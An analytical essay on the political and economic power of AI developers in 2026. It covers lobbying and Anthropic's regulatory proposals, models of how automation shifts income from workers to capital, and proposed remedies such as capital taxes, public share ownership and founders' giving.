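Nvidia and AMD lose customers because of export controls. The controls help Huawei, which makes competing chips in China. They also help American AI developers by leaving more chips for them to buy and fewer for their Chinese competitors. Some of those competitors make the open-weight models that discourage American developers from raising prices.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills on the subject: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei and Huang have disagreed over China and open models all year. Each man's position suits his company, but that does not make either of them wrong. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone with no financial stake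 in Anthropic could believe the same.

Akimitsu suggests that governments will keep using trade rules and subsidies because the most concentrated parts of the supply chain are mostly in other countries, where American antitrust law cannot reach them. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal that some chips require. Each product contains so little gallium that a higher price would matter little, but a halt in supply could stop production. Reserves of critical minerals are generally less concentrated than the refineries that process them, so governments could pay for refineries elsewhere. Folsom would have to call the owner of a subsidised refinery a political entrepreneur, even if the refinery kept chip factories running during an embargo.

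### Lobbying and the midterm elections

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, and Meta about $26 million. Like Google's lobbying spending in 2014, these sums are tiny compared with sales, and they don't show what the companies obtained.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light national rules for AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. According to Schneier and Sanders, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions on opposite sides of a single Democratic primary in New York.

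Schneier and Sanders dismiss both campaigns as marketing, because they think both companies profit when voters believe AI is powerful enough to be the world's most important problem. That may explain some of the rhetoric, but it doesn't explain well why they would pay to defeat each other's candidates. The two sides also wanted different laws, and differed most on whether states could pass their own.

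Blocking state AI laws is the clearest favour parts of the industry have sought. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which they introduced in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override some state laws but also require outside evaluators to assess the leading developers for catastrophic risk.

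Companies have a fair argument for one national law. Complying with fifty different sets of state rules would be a nuisance for Google and might ruin a startup. But the 2025 ban would have blocked state rules without putting a national law in their place, which would have given companies much more than consistency.

The money has not made AI executives popular. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the executives were becoming a "monumental political liability".

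### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord also encouraged companies across the industry to take steps like Anthropic's earlier promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

The companies got no money or legal protection from the accord, but their promise to police themselves may make Congress feel less need to pass a law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, observed in early December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord is voluntary and places no burden on startups that never signed it, so it shouldn't keep others out, which is the usual fear when big companies write the rules. Its main weakness is that it may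 not restrain the big companies either.

### When a company asks for regulation

Amodei has asked for binding rules as well. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a broader law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and give outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could help build their successors and let the government slow down the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and that the government might have the power to block training or release.

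David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", economists' term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks meant that Anthropic was proposing rules that giant companies could afford and startups could not. He wrote that audits and evaluators were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but unworkable for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

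Sacks has an interest in the matter because he invests in startups, but his arithmetic is sound. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 per cent of its sales on it, at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, while a startup with annual sales of $40 million would spend half.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that he would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. For the largest harms, Amodei has the better argument. A claim for either $2 trillion or $10 trillion would probably bankrupt any AI developer, so the threat of lawsuits gives a developer already risking the smaller disaster little reason to prevent the larger one.

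### A useful rule that keeps rivals out

A rule can protect the public and burden rivals at the same time. Suppose a water mill's dam might burst and flood the district, and a yearly inspection costing 300 pence a mill would prevent it. The water miller asks the lord to make every mill owner pay for the inspection.

Without the inspections, rivals would copy her mill, the price would fall to 40 and her profit would disappear. With them, a rival expects to lose 300 a year if competition pushes the price down to 40, so he never builds. She pays her own 300, still earns 800 from grinding, and keeps 500. Households have a surplus of 800 instead of the 1,800 they would have with competing mills. They are better off with the rule only if the floods would have cost them more than 1,000 a year.

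The miller therefore gains from a rule that costs her money. She may be sincere about the floods, and the rule may be worth having, but there may still be a better one. If the lord paid the inspectors out of a tax on households, two mills could compete. The inspections would cost 600, and households would have 1,200 a year left and no floods. When a company asks for regulation, we can learn more by comparing its proposal with other ways of getting the same protection than by guessing at its motives.

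### Comparing Anthropic's two proposals

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but does not want Amodei, whose company is winning the race, to set the pace. An outsider who shares that worry can check who pays for a rule, who chooses the examiners, whether the company proposing the rule obeys it first, whether the rule exempts small firms, and whether anyone can make it stricter later.

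The public can check two proposals from Anthropic. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft also differs a good deal from what Amodei proposed six weeks later.

| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
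|---|---|---|
| **Examiners** | Evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Outside evaluators have access like an employee's |
| **Developers covered** | Those training models with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of the most advanced models |
| **Power to stop a model** | A federal court, if the danger is imminent and very large | The government, before training or release |
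| **State safety laws** | Federal law overrides those on advanced models | States may go further in most areas |

The draft bill handled the choice of evaluators poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the bill barred developers from making an evaluator's payment depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Hashim quotes, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

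Public examiners might be better than private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing another proposal for federal testing, points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster than creating a private auditing industry. Public funding would also spare small companies the expense. However, a company's willingness to accept public examination does not prove that its motives are good. In 1906 the big Chicago meatpackers accepted federal inspection, which reassured foreign buyers, but fought a plan to charge them for it. Congress gave the inspectors $3 million a year of public money instead.

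The draft would also have made a dangerous model hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users, but according to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft did not tell it to consider how the public might suffer if the model was not blocked. The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this restriction would probably make a model harder to block than under existing law.

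Sacks attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he feared the limit of 10²⁵ operations would eventually catch much smaller companies. DeepSeek's $5 million V3 model used about a third of that amount. At the same rate, a startup would reach the limit by spending about $17 million on computing. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ would spare the startup, but it would also exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Compute is therefore a poor way to separate giants from startups, and a limit based on sales would work better.

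An exemption for small firms is good evidence that a rule's author is not trying to keep rivals out, but even a well-designed exemption could be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If a startup's model could help someone make a biological weapon, its founder's low income would not reduce the danger.

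Anthropic already follows part of Amodei's November outline, though nobody yet requires it to. It has outside evaluators inside the company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the state of the art to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei proposes for the law. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. The delay could be a real sacrifice in such a close race, but outsiders cannot easily check when training would otherwise have begun.

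How much a compulsory wait would help Anthropic depends on which developers it covered. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and the law imposes a three-month wait. If everyone has to wait after each new model, the leader stays six months ahead. If only models that advance the state of the art trigger the wait, the follower can keep working and the lead shrinks to three months. Anthropic's voluntary wait is triggered only by models that advance the state of the art. It would be odd for a leader to want a law like that if its only aim was to stay ahead.

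The charge of capture is therefore stronger against the October draft than against the November outline. Sacks is probably right that the draft's limit was too low, but the draft's more serious fault was that it protected Anthropic from the government. Hashim attributes this protection to the Trump administration's recent targeting of the company, which makes it understandable but not good policy.

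Anthropic has disowned some of the draft. Its head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was not precise enough and would change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei had not read the text and said his staff had gone beyond their task. Even so, Congress could have passed the draft, while the outline is an essay. Until Anthropic turns the essay into a bill, the draft should count for more as evidence of what rules the company would accept.

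### Railway corruption and the gaps in the record

The media scholar Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, fears that AI will bring back the politics of the railway age. Zuckerman starts with the scale of the spending. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centres will cost the United States $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.63 per cent of its output a year. The railways took 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. Most of the AI spending is still a forecast. Schneier and Sanders's estimate of $750 billion for 2026 is roughly 2.3 per cent of output, about the same share as the railways.

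Zuckerman argues that only the best-financed companies can afford to train the leading models, and that such concentrated wealth turns into political power, as it did when the trusts bribed politicians to overlook their monopolies. Luigi Zingales similarly describes how money and political power reinforce each other. Zuckerman adds that railway owners could make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put a station, and expects AI companies to have a similar hidden influence over what people find and choose.

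The comparison is weaker on the methods of influence. Nothing in the public record of AI companies closely matches the cheap Crédit Mobilier shares that Oakes Ames sold to other congressmen. Most of their known political spending is legal, and they or their executives have disclosed much of it. The railways also needed public land and loans, whereas AI developers have raised most of their money privately. Developers mainly need government permission, which can be worth as much as a land grant without appearing in any budget. They need it to connect to the grid, to export, to release a model, or to train on other people's work.

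Disclosure rules also leave out much ordinary influence. A lobbying report gives the amount spent and the subjects discussed, but not the wording a company proposed. The public learned what Anthropic's draft said because someone leaked it. Executives who spend little time lobbying need not register as lobbyists. Parekh reports that Huang briefed two House committees behind closed doors in December 2026.

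Campaign records have similar gaps. Leading the Future must name its donors, but Public First Action does not have to, and Anthropic's $20 million is known because Anthropic announced it. Brockman gave his money personally, so a search for OpenAI's donations would miss it. The White House's October 2025 list of donors to its new ballroom included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but gave no amounts.

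Local records can be even less complete, because officials sometimes sign confidentiality agreements with data-centre developers before residents know which company is coming. Some favours leave almost no record. For example, an agency that decides not to investigate a company seldom publishes its reasons, and the company may not have needed to ask for leniency.

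## Economic models in which machines replace workers

A captain of industry benefits other people partly because he needs them. James J. Hill needed farmers along his railway. Andrew Carnegie needed thousands of men to make his steel and customers who could pay for it, and governments drew revenue from what these people earned and bought. Being needed also gave people some power over the owner. The Homestead steelworkers lost their 1892 strike, but Carnegie's company could not run the mill again until it had found men to replace them.

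Owners whose machines can do the work need fewer people. In economic models of this change, a country's output, wages and workers' bargaining power can move in different directions.

### A larger output and a smaller share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. How the split changes as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily employers can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, employers use s per cent more machines per worker. In a standard model, capital's share of income is

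a·k^r / (a·k^r + 1 − a), where r = (s − 1)/s.

Here k is capital per worker, which starts at 1, and a is capital's initial share. Suppose a is 0.4 and s is 2, so that r is 0.5. If capital per worker grows a hundredfold, k^r is 10 and capital's share rises to 4/4.6, or 87 per cent. Output per worker is then about 21 times its initial level. Workers get only 13 per cent of this larger total, but the wage is still about 4.6 times what it was.

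The results are very different for other values of s:

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Output per worker | Capital's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.7% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 87% | 4.6 times |
| Infinite | 41 times | 99% | Unchanged |

Workers are better off in the third row, where they receive 13 per cent of income, than in the first, where they receive more than 99 per cent, so a falling labour share does not prove that anyone has become poorer. But it affects who can pay for lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns. In the third row, owners of capital begin with two thirds as much income as workers and end with nearly seven times as much.

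In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) notes that most estimates from past data put s well below 1. History has therefore been more like the first row, where machines are of little use without people to run them.

### When wages fall

Adding capital never lowers the wage in this formula, but a new technology can if it raises a by letting machines take over tasks that only people could do before. If a rises from 0.4 to 0.95 while capital per worker grows a hundredfold and s stays at 2, output grows 91-fold and the wage falls by a fifth. With that much new capital, the wage falls only if a rises above about 0.94.

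Wages can also fall for one group of workers while the average wage rises. If customers would be just as happy with a machine, a translator cannot charge more than the machine costs, and has to charge less each time the machine gets cheaper.

Workers can lose capital as well. If investors put their money into data centres instead of factories and offices, k falls for everyone who would have worked there, and so do their wages. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) show that automation can also raise the return on wealth, so that owners collect much of the extra output while wages stagnate.

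### Monopoly and competition in AI

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) ask how much it matters whether one company or many produce AI. They sort workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. AI can replace some workers, such as customer service staff and routine programmers. Others, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or do other work. A third group, such as nurses, is neither replaced by AI nor involved in building it, and its wages rise in line with national income.

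A simple case of the model leaves out the third group and has equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders. Each group starts with half of a total income of 100. AI then becomes four times as productive as it was when employers first found it worth using.

| Income | Before AI | Competing AI companies | One AI monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| AI builders | 50 | 100 | 72 |
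| Monopolist's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 119 |

The monopolist keeps the price of AI high by producing less of it. People usually condemn robber barons for this, but in this model it protects the workers whom AI would replace, because their wage is tied to the price of AI. Competing companies lower that price, as captains of industry are praised for doing, and the replaceable workers lose half their income, so without redistribution they should prefer the monopolist.

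With redistribution, they no longer have to. If AI companies compete, the government can take 25 from the builders and give it to the replaceable workers, which restores the workers to 50 and leaves the builders with 75. Under monopoly, the replaceable workers are 15 short of 50. Even if the government took almost all of the monopolist's profit, it would need another 3 from the builders, who would keep 69. Capping the price of AI at its competitive level would restore the larger total that competition produces.

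Taxing a monopolist's profit from AI cannot cover workers' losses at first, because the monopolist sells little AI at a small margin while the AI's price lowers the pay of everyone who competes with it. In a simulation by Jackson and Kanik, profit could cover those losses only once AI was about 5.9 times as productive as at the start. If the government only wants to keep replaceable workers from losing, the required tax rate on builders rises and later falls, because the builders' income grows so much, but the rate has to keep rising if everyone is to gain in proportion.

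When replaceable workers retrain as builders, more people earn builders' higher wages, but the gap between the two groups' wages stays the same. Builders' wages fall, which makes AI cheaper and lowers the wages of those who are still replaceable.

The model makes redistribution look easier than it would be. It assumes that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax, that the government wants to compensate the losers, and that the monopolist spends nothing on lobbying against this. It also does not settle whether monopoly profits might pay for faster progress. The "builders" need not be engineers. Jackson and Kanik say that owners of computing power, energy or land would gain in the same way if AI production needed those resources, and chip makers already collect much of the profit from AI. In their model, when AI can help to build AI, the period in which it displaces workers never ends.

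### Trammell and Patel on inherited capital

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

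Trammell and Patel object that capital used to run short of workers, so accumulating more of it lowered the return on machines and raised wages. Similarly, if the owners of oases in a desert keep digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls so far that they earn less in total than before, while everyone else gets cheap water. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that American capital had not been a good substitute for labour. They expect that once robots can do all the work, including making more robots, owners will keep accumulating capital without running short of workers, until nearly all income goes to capital.

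Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house does not help build or run robots.

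Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen from there. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000, and ordinary savers can't easily buy into them. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion by the time the public could buy its shares. New entrepreneurs have often displaced old money, but that stops when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for their underused workers. If they are right, how a family got rich before the change would hardly matter. Hill's fortune and a fortune made from government favours would grow equally fast if their heirs saved and invested alike.

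Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but doubts that it will reach 100. For that to happen, either people would have to be worse than machines at everything, even after allowing for comparative advantage, or capital would have to grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always exceeds the return savers demand plus the machine's depreciation. If savers want 3 per cent a year and AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, the return has to stay above 33 per cent forever. The fast progress that makes machines good substitutes for workers also raises depreciation, because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner.

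This is a strong argument against the endpoint, but a society in which owners of capital receive 80 per cent of income would still have most of the political problems that Trammell and Patel describe. Other critics think property rights would not last that long. *Dos Capital*, a reply by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Trammell and Patel's essay assumes, without saying so, that the world will still support human beings. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sees a contradiction between all-powerful AI and stable property laws.

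### The labour share in 2026

American workers' share of income is already at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8 per cent of output in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau's index, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell again in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 per cent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of national income, and reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that profits took a record share.

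AI cannot have caused most of the decline in the labour share. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts the share at 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The bureau's index implies that it was about 56 per cent in 2017, so roughly 8 points of the 11-point decline had already happened by then, five years before ChatGPT appeared. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

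Real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. These figures don't look like the example in which s is 2 and the wage rises while the labour share falls. However, one year is too short to show a trend, and inflation can hold down real pay for reasons unrelated to machines.

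Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the decline in labour's share of income. His October essay argues that spending on data centres, which use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, is crowding out investment in houses and factories, which would have employed more. He therefore predicts slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The effect on wages could occur even if AI never did anyone's job, and it should ease if the building boom ends. Krugman also thinks a falling labour share is worse when a few people own most of the capital, because the extra income gives a small, very rich class more power.

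Others expect human work to keep its value. Thompson points out that farming once employed most people and now employs few, and that the rest found other work that customers valued. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that many workers will compete less with AI than with other people who have learned to use it. Even Trammell and Patel accept that if important goods and services still need people, demand for those people could rise enough to raise the labour share.

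The farming example is less reassuring than it looks, because tractors could not do the office jobs that farm workers moved into, whereas AI may learn new jobs as quickly as people do. Some jobs should survive because customers want a person to do them, as they may with concerts or nursery teaching. But those workers would have less power than steelworkers had, because a strike by musicians, for example, would not stop factories or data centres from running.

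### Carvalho on owners who need nobody

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes the worst outcome of this loss of power in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay rather than a mathematical model. He calls this outcome a "tail risk", meaning it is unlikely but extreme.

The process begins with ordinary politics, as governments that want growth and fear China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, privacy and copyright. They also help finance the companies, guard their secrets and draw them into the security services. With cheap capital and lighter rules, the companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that use AI. A firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI is then as trapped as the oil producers along the only pipeline, so its AI supplier can take most of its profit. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". An AI company in this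 position could also punish a critic or a country by cutting off access to its models.

All this depends on AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho, writing just after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model, accepted that cheap AI would greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks democracy could still fail, because elites supported public schools, health care and the vote partly out of a need for capable workers and a fear of strikes and riots. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, his blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food.

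Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages and spends the profit on food, clothes and servants, and the government taxes it at each step. If the family instead uses the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, it sells nothing and pays nobody, so the government has very little to tax just as more people need help. The family also has no material reason to support a basic income. Carvalho adds that AI surveillance makes protest harder, citing research that found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced it.

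Parts of this argument are unconvincing. Robots would not abolish the gains from trade, which a family gives up if it makes everything for itself, so even very rich owners would probably keep buying and selling things that governments can tax. Carvalho also treats the elite as a single actor, while real owners compete and sometimes want voters on their side. And people can have political power without being useful to employers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions because pensioners vote.

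His argument is stronger when he says that the economic need for workers has helped to protect the vote, and that competition between AI companies would not replace that protection. His main remedy is competition policy that aims to limit economic control as well as keep prices low. He says this would slow the black hole but would not make anyone need workers again. He also suggests choosing some legislators at random, and wants rich countries outside the United States to develop their own AI.

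Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that people have power if they are needed for production or can destroy it, and that the ability to destroy may still be widespread when jobs no longer are. But nobody can call back an engineered virus the way workers can end a strike when the employer gives way. Trammell and Patel say only that it should be possible, "with some imagination", to design a safer form of shared power.

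### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

A government funded by oil can hire foreign experts, buy weapons and hand out jobs without taxing its citizens much, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in a 2025 series of essays that AI could have the same effect on governments everywhere. They called this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that some economists and political scientists see in oil states.

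The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports were less democratic. But oil states may differ from others in ways that oil did not cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments of developing countries took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

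If Ross and Andersen are right, oil hinders democracy mainly when the revenue goes straight to the government. Norway is the exception usually cited. When it found oil in 1969, it already had free elections, honest officials and citizens used to paying taxes and complaining about how the state spent them. This suggests rich democracies might survive an intelligence curse better than poor autocracies would, especially if they prepare before most people lose their bargaining power.

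AI also differs from oil in ways that make it look worse. Oil doesn't replace teachers or police, so even the richest oil state needs people for nearly everything except selling oil. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together bring in only about 5 per cent of the world's income. Wages bring in more than half, so a technology that replaced most labour would give its owners a far larger income than oil has ever produced.

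### Taxes, shares and gifts

Since a fortune made honestly could have these effects as easily as one made dishonestly, some proposed remedies would apply regardless of how people got rich. The most discussed is a tax on capital. Trammell and Patel call for a high tax whose rate rises with wealth. They also call for particularly heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people seem less eager to save for their heirs than for themselves. Some AI developers accept the general idea. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that the answer will "involve taxes on people like me".

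However, capital can leave. If machines earn 5 per cent a year, an investor who puts all new money into the lower-taxed of two countries needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If machines earn 100 per cent, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax has to be international, but they admit that agreement will become harder to reach as the rewards of being a tax haven grow.

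Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers, because savers who dislike the after-tax return can spend their money instead. Investors then build fewer machines, and wages fall. If savers insist on a fixed return, a small tax lowers workers' wages by about as much as it raises, so they roughly break even if they receive all the revenue. A larger tax leaves them worse off even then. This objection is serious as long as most people live on wages, but weak in the world that Trammell and Patel describe, where people without capital have almost no wages to lose.

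The objection is also weaker for rents. A tax on the water miller's stream does not make the stream go away, and a tax on profits from holding a scarce power connection would not stop anyone from building a useful machine. But such profits are hard to separate from the reward for a better product, just as it is hard to tell robber barons from captains of industry. A flat tax on consumption avoids this problem. Trammell and Patel note that such a tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not discourage saving, but it would not stop a few people from ending up with all the capital.

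Governments could instead own shares in AI companies, as the United States already owns part of Intel. Public ownership works even if nobody can tell rents from other profits, because the public gets its fraction of both. But a small stake would pay little. A tenth of Anthropic, at the price of its first public shares, would be worth about $440 per American, and a 5 per cent return would pay each of them $22 a year. To replace wages, the public would have to own a large part of the economy.

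State ownership could also recreate the resource curse it was meant to prevent, since a government funded by AI dividends needs taxpayers as little as one funded by oil. Alaska reduces this problem by paying residents part of the return on its oil fund, as it has since 1982, so that voters notice when politicians take more for the budget. A government could go further and give each citizen shares outright. Some people would sell them and spend the money, and in an automated economy they might never be able to earn it back. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people could spend.

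Founders can also give their money away. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. If every founder and employee gave away 80 per cent of the $433 billion in shares they held after the first day's trading, and the money were divided equally among Americans, each American would get a single payment of about $1,000. That could not support a population without wages, though giving on that scale could do a great deal for medical research or for very poor countries.

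Gifts also leave control with the founder, who chooses the cause and often the people who run the foundation. American foundations must usually spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher. A foundation that earned 20 per cent and spent 5 per cent would double in size about every five years, and its trustees would not answer to voters, customers or workers.

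## Scenario studies and expert surveys of the power AI developers hold

Taxes and gifts change who has the money from AI, but they don't change what an AI system lets its owner do. A model that can break into computer networks can still do so after its developer's founders have given away their fortunes. Tests can measure some of these abilities, but to judge how people might use them, researchers have to rely on scenarios and expert surveys, which are weaker evidence than prices or court records.

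### Nozick's question and Pettit's

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they got it. Owners are entitled to what they took from nature without wronging anyone, and to what a rightful owner freely gave or sold them. In his best-known example, a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, which makes him $250,000 richer by the end of the season. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick saw no injustice in the result. The same reasoning would also cover Burton Folsom's market entrepreneur, who gets rich because customers choose to buy his products.

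In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit describes domination as the power to interfere with another person at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master is still in his power and has to keep him kind. Pettit thinks people are free only if something other than the goodwill of the powerful, such as a court, protects them.

Suppose the water miller's dam has a gate that only she can open, and opening it would flood the houses below. She built the dam on her own land with her own money and has never opened the gate. Nozick would find nothing wrong with how she got this power, but Pettit would point out that her neighbours will hesitate to quarrel with her about the price of flour.

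Nozick has a good reply, which is that owning something never gave anyone the right to do whatever they liked with it. He wrote that he could leave his knife anywhere he wanted, but not in your chest. The law can therefore punish the miller if she opens the gate. Some acts are harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong, and Nozick also considered a principle that would let the state forbid such an act only if it is part of a plan to do the wrong. Without some such limit, a government could disarm or lock up almost anyone for what they might choose to do, and it would dominate people more than any miller could.

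This reply works for knives because a murderer still has to face the police, but it works less well for a capability that might let its holder overpower the police. Nozick also allowed exceptions. He thought society could stop people from doing very risky things, even if they meant no harm, provided it compensated them. He also thought that the owner of the only water hole left in a desert could not charge whatever he liked, even if he had acquired it honestly and the others had dried up by chance. By contrast, a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it leaves nobody worse off than if he had never invented it. A developer whose model finds new medicines is like the researcher. But if the model can also break into other people's computers, it exposes them to a new danger, so even Nozick's theory gives some grounds for restricting it.

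Pettit's test has the opposite fault of counting too much as domination. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that enough neighbours could always gang up on anyone, so by Pettit's standard nobody is ever free. Pettit's usual answer is that an unorganised crowd cannot act as one, so it only has the potential to dominate. This answer depends on organising being difficult, but someone who could direct a million copies of an obedient AI system would not have to persuade anybody.

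### Ranking tycoons by their employees

The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* tries to measure the power of business leaders directly. The magazine chose the five most important people in each of 11 waves of American technology over the past 150 years. It compared their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, their personal wealth, and a subjective estimate of how firmly they controlled their companies. It scaled the figures to the economy or population of the time. The magazine admitted that the data on many earlier tycoons were poor.

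Henry Ford ranked first. He held assets worth more than 1 per cent of America's yearly output, his family owned all of his company after 1919, and the company employed about 0.15 per cent of the population in 1925. John D. Rockefeller was richer but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos ranked fourth, Elon Musk eighth and Mark Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of businesses other than AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all ranked in the lower half.

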